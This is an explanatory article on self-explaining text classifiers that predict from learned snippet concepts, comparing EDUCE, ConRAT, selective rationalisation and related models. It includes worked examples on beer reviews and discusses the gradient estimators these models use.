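# Self-explaining text models that predict from learned snippet concepts, and how they differ from topic models

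## What does it mean to explain a text classifier's decision with concepts?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a document, such as "spam" to an email or "positive" to a product review. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples by adjusting hundreds of thousands of numbers, often many more. Nobody can tell from those numbers why a document got a given label. Explaining a decision means giving a person a readable account of what led to it. Since 2019 a few researchers have built classifiers that explain their decisions with concepts, which are recurring themes the model learns during training. Each concept comes with a few words from the document and adds its own share to the output.

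Beer reviews are the usual test data. In *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews*, McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2012) gathered about 1.59 million reviews from the website BeerAdvocate, where users write free text and rate a beer's look, smell, feel, taste and overall impression. Later papers mostly call the first three appearance, aroma and palate. One review is of a Californian ale named Partridge in a Pear Tree. Its first sentence describes a dark brown beer with a tan head, the second praises the aroma, the third covers body and carbonation, the next two cover taste, and the last calls the beer "a nice quad" (short for quadrupel, a strong style of ale). The reviewer gave 4.5 stars for smell and feel and 4 for everything else.

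A classifier with a single output has to reduce all of this to one label. Antognini and Faltings (2021), in *Rationalization through Concepts*, count an overall rating of three stars or more as positive, so the overall label here is "positive". In this literature, "overall" can refer either to the label for the whole document or to a fifth aspect, the part of the text where the reviewer sums up. An explanation of the overall label should show how the tan head, the aroma, the body, the taste and the closing remark contributed to it.

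### Explaining afterwards or by design

The common way to explain a neural network is to train it first and analyze it afterward, which is called post-hoc explanation. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) reviews the main techniques. Some delete parts of the input and measure how the output changes. If removing the word "excellent" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.80, they attribute the difference of 0.15 to that word. Others fit a simple, readable model to the classifier's outputs, or use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input. These techniques have the advantage of working on existing classifiers, but the explanation comes from a separate procedure that can misdescribe what the classifier does.

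Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, showed that post-hoc explanations can be unstable. They added a little random noise to a picture of a handwritten digit. The network's predicted probability changed by no more than one part in ten thousand, yet the explanations from several popular post-hoc methods changed considerably. This makes the explanations hard to use, because a person who sees two nearly identical pictures with the same prediction expects the same reason. It does not quite prove the explanations false, since a network's gradient can differ sharply between two nearly identical inputs.

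The alternative is a self-explaining model, whose explanation is a step of its own computation. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) sort such networks into five families by what the explanation consists of: scores for parts of the input, transparent functions, concepts, comparisons with stored examples, or logical rules. The advantage of these models is that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it shows what the model used. But this is guaranteed only for the step shown, and how the network arrived at that step may remain obscure, which matters for text.

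### Predicting from a few selected words

For text, the best-known self-explaining design is selective rationalisation. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, split the classifier into two networks. The generator reads the whole review and assigns each word a probability of selection. A draw from those probabilities produces a mask, a row of zeros and ones with one entry per word. The predictor (their paper calls it the encoder) then receives only the words marked 1 and computes the output from them. Those words are the rationale. Nobody tells the generator which words to select; it learns from the predictor's success or failure, plus two penalties. For a review x with true rating y and a mask z, the cost is

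cost = (prediction from the selected words − y)² + λ₁ · (number of selected words) + λ₂ · (number of switches in z)

where a switch is any place at which the mask changes from 0 to 1 or back, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalties. The masks 0 0 1 1 1 0 and 1 0 1 0 1 0 both select three words, but the first has two switches and the second has five, so the second costs more. The penalties push the generator towards a few connected phrases, and the squared error keeps it from discarding words that the predictor needs. Because a word is either in or out, the training signal cannot flow smoothly back through the mask, and Lei and colleagues had to estimate it by sampling masks and averaging.

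The method worked rather well on beer reviews. For appearance, the model selected 14% of the text, and 96.3% of the selected words came from sentences that annotators had assigned to appearance. The figures were 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate, with 7% of the text selected for each. An attention model, which spreads graded weights over all the words, reached 80.6%, 88.4% and 65.3% with about the same number of words. However, Lei and colleagues made the task easier by training a separate model for each aspect on that aspect's own star rating, and by choosing reviews in which the ratings of different aspects were less correlated than usual.

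The design also guarantees that words outside the rationale contribute nothing to the predictor's computation. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) cite this as one of its main attractions, but show that a rationale can be perfectly faithful in this sense and still tell the reader nothing about what is being reviewed. In an example they admit they picked for effect, a model correctly predicts a positive judgement of a beer's appearance from a rationale that consists only of a full stop. The generator, which reads the whole review, had learned to select full stops in positive reviews and avoid them in negative ones, and the predictor had learned to treat a selected full stop as a sign of a positive review.

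In a more systematic test from the same paper, a generator learned to select about a tenth of each review without regard to the label, and a predictor was trained on these fragments. It reached roughly 95% accuracy on its training reviews. A predictor trained on full texts reached only about 58% on the same fragments, which suggests that they contained little real sentiment and that the first predictor had learned accidental patterns in the selection. The first predictor's advantage did not carry over well to new reviews.

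Researchers have tried several solutions. Brinner and Zarrieß train the classifier on the complete text and use the rationale only to explain its predictions, which prevents a private code from developing between generator and predictor. However, the output no longer passes through the rationale, so the model is no longer self-explaining in the strict sense. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) drops the requirement that the selected words reproduce the prediction, and instead looks for the words to which the network's internal representation responds most strongly. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) analyzes decisions of the European Court of Human Rights with a method that still uses the older requirements that rationales be compact and sufficient.

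### Counting agreement with human readers

One way to catch meaningless rationales is to compare them with words that people have marked. For beer reviews, McAuley and colleagues needed two attempts to get reliable labels. They first paid crowd workers to assign the sentences of 1,000 reviews to aspects, but the workers agreed with the researchers' own labels only about 30% of the time, hardly better than chance. Two recruits who had passed a short quiz on beer then labelled the same reviews and agreed with each other almost perfectly.

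The comparison is done by counting words. The first sentence of the Partridge review, "Dark brown with a light tan head, minimal lace and low retention," has twelve words, and the annotators labeled it appearance. Suppose a model selects ten consecutive words for appearance, from "head" through "Excellent aroma of dark" in the next sentence. Six of those ten words are in the labeled sentence.

- Precision is the share of selected words that people marked: 6/10 = 0.60.
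- Recall is the share of marked words that the model selected: 6/12 = 0.50.
- Rationale F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.60 × 0.50 / (0.60 + 0.50), or about 0.55.

The harmonic mean is low if either number is low, so a model cannot score well by selecting one safe word or the entire review. Whole-sentence marks make the measure a little unfair, since a model that skips "with" and "a" loses recall, and a model limited to ten words can never recover all twelve. People do not reach 1.0 either. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) compared individual annotators of film reviews with the majority of annotators and found an average F1 of about 0.80.

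DeYoung and colleagues also distinguish between plausible rationales, which agree with people's, and faithful ones, which the model relied on. They test faithfulness by erasing the rationale and measuring how far the probability of the predicted label falls. A drop from 0.9 to 0.3 suggests that the erased words mattered, while a drop from 0.9 to 0.88 suggests that the model did not need them. A rationale can be plausible without being faithful, and the full stop shows that it can also be faithful without being plausible.

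### What one rationale leaves out

Even a rationale that works as intended can leave part of the decision unexplained. McAuley and colleagues imagine a beer with a bad taste and a good palate, which a reviewer might describe as having "stale hops, but a velvety body". Suppose the overall label is positive and the rationale is exactly those six words. The rationale is short, readable and relevant to the verdict, but the predictor processes the words together through a neural network and returns one number. A reader cannot tell whether the body outweighed the hops, or whether the hops counted against the beer at all. As Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola write, the method is transparent about what part of the input it uses, "but not how it uses it".

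Selecting more phrases would not help, because the predictor would still mix them. Training one model per aspect, as Lei and colleagues did, does not help much either. It requires a rating for every aspect, which most document collections lack, and it explains each aspect's rating separately but not how the aspects combine into the overall rating. *Textual Explanations and Critiques in Recommendation Systems* (Antognini, 2022), a doctoral thesis, uses one model for documents with several labels and a more general model for documents with only one.

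A rationale also has no link to rationales in other documents. If a model selects "velvety body" in one review and "low carbonation" in another, its output does not show that both describe palate. Anyone studying how the classifier treats palate in general has to sort the phrases by hand.

### Adding up concepts

A much older kind of model does show how things combine. Suppose a website predicted a beer's overall rating from its four other ratings by linear regression:

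f(x) = θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃ + θ₄x₄

If the coefficient θ for smell is 0.4, one more star for smell raises the prediction by 0.4, whatever the other ratings are. Each input has a meaning, each coefficient gives the direction and size of that input's effect, and the terms add up without interacting. But a text does not come with four meaningful ratings, and fixed coefficients are too rigid for most tasks.

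Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola keep the sum and loosen both parts of it. They let the coefficients vary with the input, with a neural network computing them afresh each time, and they replace the raw inputs by a small number K of concepts. Leaving out the constant, the result is

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + θ₂(x)h₂(x) + … + θ_K(x)h_K(x)

Here hᵢ(x) is the degree to which concept i is present in the input x, and θᵢ(x) is how much that concept counts for this input, and in which direction. In an invented example, a fruity aroma present to degree 0.9 with a coefficient of 2 adds 1.8, and a thin body present to degree 0.5 with a coefficient of −1 subtracts 0.5, for a total of 1.3. The explanation is the list of concepts with their degrees and coefficients. If hᵢ(x) = xᵢ and every θᵢ is constant, the model is an ordinary linear regression.

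The freedom of θ is dangerous, because the formula by itself guarantees nothing. Let h₁(x) equal 1 for every input and let θ₁(x) be an arbitrary deep network. The model still has the right form, and it explains nothing whatsoever. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore add a regulariser, an extra term in the training loss that rewards something other than correct prediction. Theirs penalises the size of

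∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)

where ∇f(x) says how the output changes when the input changes slightly, and J(x) says how the concepts change. If the coefficients really were constants, the difference would be zero. Keeping it small makes the model behave, near any given input, like a linear model in its concepts. It also disposes of the cheat: a concept that never changes has J(x) = 0, so the penalty falls on any variation in the output at all. On handwritten digits this cost little, with accuracy at 99.11% without the penalty and 98.7% at its strongest setting.

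*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) describes additive scores, over single inputs or higher-level features, as the typical output of self-explaining models. It proposes instead to explain a prediction with a small set of inputs that is sufficient to determine it.

A sum is only as readable as the things it adds. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask three things of concepts:

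- **Fidelity.** The concepts together should preserve the relevant information in the input. (This is a demand on what the concepts contain, and differs from an explanation's being faithful.)
- **Diversity.** A few concepts that do not overlap should be enough to represent an input.
- **Grounding.** A person should be able to grasp at once what a concept means.

They pursued fidelity with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an input into a few numbers and rebuild the input from them. They pursued diversity by training the network to keep most of those numbers near zero, and grounding by showing each concept with the training examples that scored highest on it. One concept learned from the digits seems to stand for diagonal strokes, which are common in sevens. The experiments covered images and tables of data, but only the image models learned their concepts; the models for tables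 used the raw columns as concepts. They named language as one of the natural next steps.

The autoencoder may not have been much use there. A person can look at a dozen handwritten sevens and see the stroke they share. But the beer reviews in Antognini and Faltings's sample average 184 words, and a reader given a dozen that score highly on one of the autoencoder's hidden numbers would have to guess which words were responsible.

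### Concepts made of snippets

Selective rationalisation supplies what is missing by selecting words from the document. A snippet is a run of consecutive words from a document. A snippet concept is one of K slots in a model, and the model fills each slot with a snippet from every document it processes. The concept takes its meaning from the snippets that fill its slot across many reviews. Most people would say that a slot holding "light tan head" for the Partridge review and "fluffy white head" for another is about appearance. The model does not name the slot, so the reader supplies a name. Because a review may not mention carbonation, for example, the model also needs a presence score, a 0 or 1 that records whether the document expresses the concept.

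Two models use this design. One is EDUCE, developed at Facebook AI Research (Bouchacourt and Denoyer, 2019). For each concept, it picks a snippet of three to ten words and uses it to decide whether the concept is present. It then predicts the label only from the resulting row of zeros and ones, not from the words themselves.

ConRAT (Antognini and Faltings) picks one fixed-length snippet per concept, drops the concepts it scores as absent, and adds up the weighted contributions of the rest. On beer reviews, it learned from only the overall label, without the ratings for separate aspects.

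Topic models also find recurring themes in a collection of documents, but they do so by modelling how the documents' words were generated, and they represent each theme as a distribution over the vocabulary instead of a set of passages.

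## How does a model find a snippet for each concept and decide which concepts are present?

Before computing an output, EDUCE and ConRAT must both make discrete choices about which words go into each concept's snippet and whether the concept counts as present. These choices interfere with training, as the masks of Lei and colleagues do, and the two models work around this problem in different ways.

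### Picking the snippets

EDUCE first reads the document word by word in both directions with a bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory network), which keeps a running summary of what it has read. For each word, it joins the summaries from the two directions into a list of numbers that describes the word in context. A layer of learned weights converts each list into a score for how well the word would start a given concept's snippet. A softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. EDUCE then draws the start word at random according to these probabilities.

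Another layer scores the words as possible end words. EDUCE rules out any that would make the snippet shorter than three words or longer than ten, applies a softmax to the rest, and samples one. The snippet's probability is the start word's probability times the end word's probability given that start, so 0.5 and 0.4 would give 0.2. Bouchacourt and Denoyer note that question-answering systems find answers in a passage in much the same way. On beer reviews, the snippets for one concept included "creamy tan head" and "good head and lacing". Many snippets break off mid-phrase, like "creamy and a". This step also allows the same words to be selected for two concepts.

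ConRAT also reads the document in both directions with a recurrent network, and gives every position K scores, one per concept. For each concept it draws a start position but no end, because the user fixes the snippet length ℓ in advance. The mask for concept k then follows directly from its start position t*ₖ. In a document of T words, the entry for word t is

Mₖ,ₜ = 1 if t*ₖ ≤ t ≤ min(t*ₖ + ℓ − 1, T), and 0 otherwise.

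The minimum matters only near the end of the document, where too few words may remain for a full snippet. Antognini and Faltings used snippet lengths of 5, 10 and 20 words for beer reviews and 30 for the longer Amazon electronics reviews.

The fixed length comes from *Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which used it to select a single snippet per document. The paper also describes a more flexible alternative, penalizing length and gaps as Lei and colleagues did, but this requires careful tuning of three penalty weights. Antognini and Faltings tried a similar approach in early experiments, using K masks of free length and penalties for gaps. They report much worse results, without giving figures, and suspect that the model had too many constraints to satisfy when the label was its only strong signal. This is not really evidence against variable length itself. EDUCE's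 snippets also vary in length, but it needs no penalty for gaps because it selects a start word and an end word, which always produce an unbroken run.

### A short review with three concepts

Suppose a ConRAT model with K = 3 and ℓ = 4 receives this invented thirteen-word review: "Hazy gold with white foam, smells of lemon and grass, a fantastic beer." Suppose also that in other reviews its three concepts usually pick out words about appearance, aroma and palate. The model might produce the following.

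| Concept | Start | Snippet | Mask | Probability of presence | Presence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (appearance) | 2 | gold with white foam | 0 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 2 (aroma) | 6 | smells of lemon and | 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 3 (palate) | 10 | grass a fantastic beer | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 | 0.08 | 0 |

The generator has to select four words for concept 3, palate, even though the reviewer wrote nothing about body or carbonation. The selector has to reject those words. ConRAT multiplies each mask by its presence score, which leaves the first two masks unchanged and sets the third to all zeros. The predictor therefore receives only "gold with white foam" and "smells of lemon and".

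### From a snippet to a presence score

To score a snippet, EDUCE first replaces each word by a word vector, a list of numbers learned beforehand from a large body of text, in which words with similar uses have similar numbers. These vectors stay fixed during training. EDUCE averages them to get a single vector s for the snippet, and computes

probability that concept c is present = σ(α_c · s), where σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ).

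Here α_c is a list of learned weights for the concept, and the dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The sigmoid function σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. For example, suppose each word has only two numbers, and the vectors for "creamy", "tan" and "head" are (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 2). Their average is (2, 1). With weights of (1.5, −1), the dot product is 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88. EDUCE then draws the presence score, which has about an 88% chance of being 1.

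Averaging is simple but loses word order. "Smooth, not thin" and "thin, not smooth" have the same average, so EDUCE gives them the same probability.

Bouchacourt and Denoyer illustrate this step with a business news item. EDUCE picks "retail sales bounced back" for one concept, "the government said" for another and "a midsummer slump" for a third. It marks the first two concepts as present and the third as absent, although "a midsummer slump" is a meaningful phrase. A score of 0 means only that the best snippet the model found was not good enough evidence for that concept.

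ConRAT's selector is similar, but it learns how much each word should count. An attention mechanism gives a weight to every word inside the mask and ignores the rest. The weighted average of the word vectors represents the snippet. The selector takes the dot product of this average and a list of learned weights, then applies the sigmoid to get a probability. In the invented review, dot products of 2.2, 1.4 and −2.5 would give the probabilities in the table. The selector also contains a small convolutional network that processes three, five or seven neighbouring words at a time, so it can take some account of word order.

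EDUCE's output depends only on its presence scores, so they have to carry more information than ConRAT's. If a concept scored 1 for every mention of a beer's head, the score would not distinguish praise from criticism. A useful concept therefore has to respond to the opinion as well as the subject, unless another concept captures the opinion. ConRAT's predictor also uses the words in the snippet, so its presence score only has to determine whether those words are included in the prediction.

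### Why absent concepts need a way out

Without presence scores, every concept would contribute to every prediction. In the invented review, "grass a fantastic beer" would count as evidence about palate. Because "fantastic" helps predict a positive label, training would also encourage the model to keep using the palate slot for general praise whenever a reviewer did not mention palate. Anyone reading the slot's snippets would then find remarks on body and carbonation mixed with compliments of all kinds.

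Antognini and Faltings tested the effect of presence scores by fixing them all at 1 in a version of ConRAT with five concepts of ten words each. Accuracy on the overall label stayed about the same, at 89.74% compared with 89.64%. But the average rationale F1 fell from 0.269 to 0.214, with precision falling from 0.476 to 0.431 and recall from 0.192 to 0.150. Presence scores seem to matter for the quality of the concepts but hardly at all for the prediction.

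In EDUCE, most concepts are absent from most documents. With ten concepts and the setting that Bouchacourt and Denoyer considered the best compromise, an average of 2.4 concepts were present in each AG News item and 3.5 in each DBpedia item. AG News is a collection of news stories in four categories, and DBpedia is a collection of short encyclopedia entries in fourteen. For beer reviews, they also added a weak term to the training loss that discourages concepts from being present in every review or in none.

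For ConRAT's main results on beer reviews, however, Antognini and Faltings trained ten concepts and kept the five whose snippets overlapped least with the others. By their description, this pruning sets the presence score to 1 for the five kept concepts and to 0 for the rest, so the scores no longer depend on the review. The selector still shapes the concepts during training, but it does not determine at test time whether a particular reviewer mentioned palate. Neither paper compares presence scores with people's judgements of which aspects a review covers, so it is unclear how often the scores are right.

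### Why hard choices block the training signal

A neural network learns by gradient descent. The loss measures how wrong the network's output was. After each batch of documents, a procedure called backpropagation works backward from the loss to compute its gradient for every adjustable number in the network. Each number then moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

Gradient-based training requires small changes in the scores to cause small changes in the loss. Suppose ConRAT took the start position with the highest score, and position 1 scored 2.9 while position 2 scored 3.1. Raising the score of position 1 to 3.0 would change nothing, since ConRAT would still choose position 2. Raising it past 3.1 would switch the whole snippet at once. The loss is therefore flat almost everywhere and jumps at a few points. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for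 Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) describes the same problem for a unit that outputs 0 or 1. The unit's derivative is zero almost everywhere and infinite at the threshold, so no gradient can pass through it.

Random draws help in principle because the probabilities change smoothly, and so does the average loss over all possible draws. But computing that average exactly would require trying every combination. With ten concepts and a 184-word review, ConRAT has 184 possible starts for each concept, or about 4 × 10²² combinations, not counting presence scores. Both models therefore have to estimate the gradient. The estimates differ in bias (how far off they are on average) and variance (how much they scatter from one draw to the next).

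### Learning snippets by trial and error

For its snippets, EDUCE uses a policy gradient, a method from reinforcement learning that is also known as REINFORCE. The model draws a snippet, observes the loss, and makes that snippet more probable if the loss was low and less probable if it was high. The estimate is

(L − b) × ∇ log p(snippet)

where L is the loss, b is a baseline for comparison, and ∇ log p(snippet) is the direction that makes the drawn snippet more probable. EDUCE uses the average loss as its baseline.

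A small example shows why the baseline matters. Suppose a concept has only two candidate snippets in a review, "creamy tan head" with probability 0.7 and "12 ounce bottle" with probability 0.3. The loss would be 0.2 with the first and 0.9 with the second. Let a be the score that favours "creamy tan head". The exact gradient of the average loss with respect to a is 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.2 − 0.9) = −0.147. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so a should rise.

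Without a baseline, drawing "creamy tan head" gives an estimate of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and drawing "12 ounce bottle" gives 0.9 × (−0.7) = −0.63. The weighted average, 0.7 × 0.06 + 0.3 × (−0.63), is exactly −0.147, and Bengio and colleagues prove that this kind of estimate is correct on average. But 70% of the time the estimate has the wrong sign, so training makes the better snippet less probable. Setting the baseline b to the average loss, 0.41, changes the two estimates to −0.063 and −0.343. Their weighted average is still −0.147, but both now move a in the right direction.

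Even with a baseline, the method is noisy. EDUCE draws ten snippets at once and receives a single loss for all of them, so a good snippet can be penalized for nine bad ones. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, point out that the variance grows in proportion to the number of dimensions drawn. Bouchacourt and Denoyer give the policy gradient only a small weight, usually 0.01 or 0.1, relative to the ordinary gradient for the rest of the model.

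### Pretending the choice was smooth

EDUCE trains its presence scores with the straight-through estimator, one of the methods Bengio and colleagues compared. In the forward pass, the model uses the score of 0 or 1 that it sampled. In the backward pass, it computes gradients as if that score were the probability itself. If raising the score slightly would lower the loss, training raises the probability that the concept is present.

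The presence score is either 0 or 1, so it never rises slightly, and the straight-through estimate of the gradient can be far off in size. For example, a task might have two labels and a concept whose presence adds 4 to the score of the correct label, with no other concept present. The loss is about 0.69 if the concept is absent and 0.02 if it is present. The correct gradient for the probability of presence is the difference between them, which is −0.68 when calculated from the unrounded losses. The straight-through estimator instead returns the slope of the loss at the drawn presence score, which is −2 at 0 and −0.07 at 1. Both have the correct sign, but neither is close to −0.68.

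Wang and Bui (2026), in *Beyond ReinMax*, explain the straight-through estimator's error in general terms. On average, the estimator replaces the true difference in loss between two choices with a slope times a distance, which would be exact if the loss were a straight line. But its estimates vary less than those of REINFORCE and need only one pass through the model. A newer estimator, ReinMax, reduces the bias by using the slopes at both ends, but its estimates vary more. In one of Wang and Bui's tests, they had a standard deviation of 7.40, compared with 2.73 for straight-through. Wang and Bui propose two variants with lower variance.

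### One Gumbel-softmax draw

ConRAT draws its start positions with a related method, the straight-through Gumbel-softmax. Jang and colleagues introduced the Gumbel-softmax in 2016, and *The Concrete Distribution* (2016) arrived at the same idea independently. It separates the randomness from the probabilities. For each option i with probability πᵢ, take a random number uᵢ between 0 and 1 and turn it into noise:

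gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ)

Then choose the option with the largest log πᵢ + gᵢ. This selects each option with exactly its own probability. The choice is still a hard one, so the second half of the method puts a softmax beside it:

yᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

The y values approximate the same draw and change smoothly with the probabilities. The temperature τ controls how close the approximation is.

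Return to concept 1 in the invented review, and suppose that only three start positions have any real chance.

| Start | Snippet | π | u | g | log π + g | y at τ = 1 | Hard choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hazy gold with white | 0.6 | 0.30 | −0.19 | −0.70 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | gold with white foam | 0.3 | 0.80 | 1.50 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 1 |
| 4 | white foam smells of | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.37 | −1.94 | 0.07 | 0 |

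Position 1 was the most likely choice, but the added noise made position 2 win. Position 2 would have a y value of 0.87 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.57 at 1.5. Lower temperatures bring the blurred draw closer to the hard one but make the gradients vary more. Antognini and Faltings tried temperatures of 1.0 and 1.5.

On the way forward, ConRAT uses the hard choice and builds the mask 0 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0. On the way back, it substitutes a soft mask, in which each word's entry is the sum of the y values of all starts whose snippets would include that word. Technically this is a convolution with a row of ℓ ones. The soft mask here is

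0.25 0.93 0.93 1.00 0.75 0.07 0.07 0 0 0 0 0 0

Word 5, "foam", gets a weight of 0.68 + 0.07 = 0.75, because the snippets starting at positions 2 and 4 include it and the one starting at position 1 does not. If more weight on "foam" would improve the prediction, the gradient raises the scores of positions 2 and 4 and lowers that of position 1. The generator therefore also learns from snippets it did not choose, whereas EDUCE's policy gradient uses only the loss from the snippets it drew.

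The method of Chang and colleagues uses the same backward step but selects the highest-scoring start without noise. ConRAT's added noise lets it select other starts during training.

ConRAT samples presence scores from a relaxed Bernoulli distribution, which is the same technique with only two options. The selector's dot product for concept 1 was 2.2. If the noise for this draw is −0.4, the sum is 1.8, and at τ = 1 the sigmoid gives 0.86. Antognini and Faltings define presence scores as exactly 0 or 1, so the model must round this to 1, although their equations omit that step. Concept 3 would need noise above 2.5 to be marked present, which happens in about 8% of draws.

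### Which estimate is better

Jang and colleagues found that Gumbel-softmax did better than REINFORCE in their experiments. One task was to predict the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half, using hidden variables with ten options each. The test loss was 73.1 with REINFORCE, 61.8 with plain straight-through, 59.7 with straight-through Gumbel-softmax, and 59.0 with the version that stays blurred throughout training. Choosing among ten options is much easier than choosing among 184 start positions, so the advantage may not be the same size for snippets.

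Gumbel-softmax is also inexact. *The Concrete Distribution* describes the gradients of the blurred version as correct for a smoothed substitute problem but biased for the original one. Making a hard choice in the forward pass adds another error. *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025), a paper on image generation, shows that under certain assumptions the resulting bias remains even as the temperature approaches zero, because the model still computes its output from the hard choice and its gradient from the blurred version.

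Antognini and Faltings present ConRAT as differentiable, unlike EDUCE, which uses reinforcement learning, but ConRAT is differentiable only in the loose sense that an approximate gradient reaches every part of the model. They also blame the policy gradient for the instability of two rival methods in their experiments. The smoother training signal plausibly helps ConRAT, but neither paper reports training the same snippet model with both kinds of gradient estimate. ConRAT and EDUCE differ in too many other ways for a comparison of their results to show whether it does.

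### RANCC, a different way to join rationales and concepts

*RANCC* (Babiker, Kim and Goebel, 2020) gives each word a probability and samples a number of words that the user sets in advance. These words form a single rationale and need not be consecutive. The backward pass assigns a gradient of 1 to every selected word and 0 to the others. An LSTM reads the rationale and predicts a concept. Each concept has its own vector, and when the prediction is correct, an extra loss term pulls the average of the rationale's word vectors towards the concept's vector, so that similar rationales form a cluster.

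On film reviews, RANCC came close to the accuracy of an LSTM that read the full text, while using only 10% of the words. But it has only one concept per label, so two for film reviews (positive and negative) and four for AG News. A reader can see which words typically go with "science and technology", such as "Microsoft", "software" and "internet". For a beer review with a positive label, RANCC would report the concept "positive" and a handful of words, without separating the aroma from the palate.

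## What does the weighted sum of concepts tell a reader?

EDUCE and ConRAT both finish by adding up one term per concept. EDUCE's sum is the simpler one, because only the presence scores enter it. For each label y it computes

score(y) = δ(y,1)·z₁ + δ(y,2)·z₂ + … + δ(y,C)·z_C

where z_c is the presence score of concept c, C is the number of concepts, and δ is a learned table with one weight for every pair of label and concept. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

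Take the business story in which EDUCE marks "retail sales bounced back" and "the government said" as present and "a midsummer slump" as absent. Bouchacourt and Denoyer interpret the first two concepts as economy and politics. With invented weights, the calculation might look like this:

| Concept | Presence score | Business | World | Sports | Sci/Tech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 1 | 3.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
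| Politics | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Third concept | 0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score | | 3.5 | 3.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| Probability | | 0.61 | 0.37 | <0.01 | 0.01 |

The third concept adds nothing to the sum because its presence score is 0. Without the politics concept, the probability of Business would rise to 0.87. Without the economy concept, it would fall to 0.11, and the predicted label would change to World, with a probability of 0.82.

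In this last step, two documents with the same presence scores always get the same probabilities. Ten concepts allow only 1,024 combinations of scores, so a reader could list every output the classifier can give. The sum has no constant term, so a news story with no concepts present gets 25% for each of the four labels.

A concept's weights are informative mainly when compared across labels, though, because the softmax responds only to differences between labels. Adding 5 to all four economy weights would change no probability. The gap of 2.5 between Business and World means that the economy concept multiplies the odds of Business over World by about 12.

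Bouchacourt and Denoyer read the weights this way on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which sorts sentences from film reviews into five classes from very negative to very positive. Three of their ten concepts were common in positive sentences and one in negative sentences. This is only a correlation, but the δ table showed that the classifier also weighted these concepts towards the matching labels. As with other linear models, if two concepts nearly always occur together, weights of 2 and 2 predict about as well as weights of 4 and 0, so the split between them is close to arbitrary.

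### ConRAT's sum

ConRAT's output also depends on the words in the snippets. A recurrent network condenses snippet k into a list of numbers h′ₖ, and the model then computes

Pₖ = W h′ₖ + b

probabilities = softmax(α₁P₁s₁ + α₂P₂s₂ + … + α_K P_K s_K)

Pₖ has one entry per label, much like the output of a small classifier that sees only snippet k. The learned weights W and b are the same for all concepts. The presence score is sₖ, and αₖ is a single learned number for each concept. (It has nothing to do with the α_c that EDUCE uses to score a snippet.)

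With two labels, only the gap between the two entries of Pₖ matters. Call it dₖ, the positive entry minus the negative one. The probability of "positive" is then σ(α₁d₁s₁ + … + α_K d_K s_K). Here is the invented review about the hazy gold beer again, with invented weights:

| Concept | Snippet | s | α | d | Contribution αds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (appearance) | gold with white foam | 1 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
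| 2 (aroma) | smells of lemon and | 1 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 (palate) | (blank) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 |

The total is 1.8, which gives a probability of 0.86. The palate row shows why the formula multiplies by the presence score even though the mask has already blanked the snippet. The network still produces a number for a blank snippet, and that number should not count toward the total.

Removing appearance lowers the probability to 0.65, and removing aroma lowers it to 0.77. The contributions add up exactly in the total, but not in the probability. Removing aroma lowers the probability by 9 percentage points when appearance is present and by 15 points when appearance has already been removed. Contributions to the total are therefore a better basis for comparing concepts.

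Removing a term from the sum is also different from deleting the corresponding words from the review. If the reviewer had never written "smells of lemon and grass", the generator would have read a different text. It might have put "a fantastic beer" in the aroma slot and changed the other snippets too. The sum shows exactly how the predictor used the snippets it received, but not what the model would predict for a review with different words.

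### What the weights identify

The product αₖPₖsₖ shows how much a concept contributed to the prediction for a particular document. Antognini and Faltings describe αₖ itself as the degree to which a concept contributes to the prediction. But α is the same for every document, unlike the coefficients θ(x) of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, so it cannot explain a particular prediction. In the example, aroma has the larger α but contributes half as much as appearance. If the review had said "smells of wet cardboard", d₂ might have been −2, and the same α of 1.2 would have given a contribution of −2.4 and a probability of 0.23.

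The size of α is arbitrary too. Doubling every α and halving W and b leaves each product the same, so training does not favor one version over the other. The sign is also arbitrary, because reversing the signs of all the α's, W and b leaves the products unchanged. Antognini and Faltings call the aggregation a weighted average, but the formula does not require the α's to be positive or to add up to 1.

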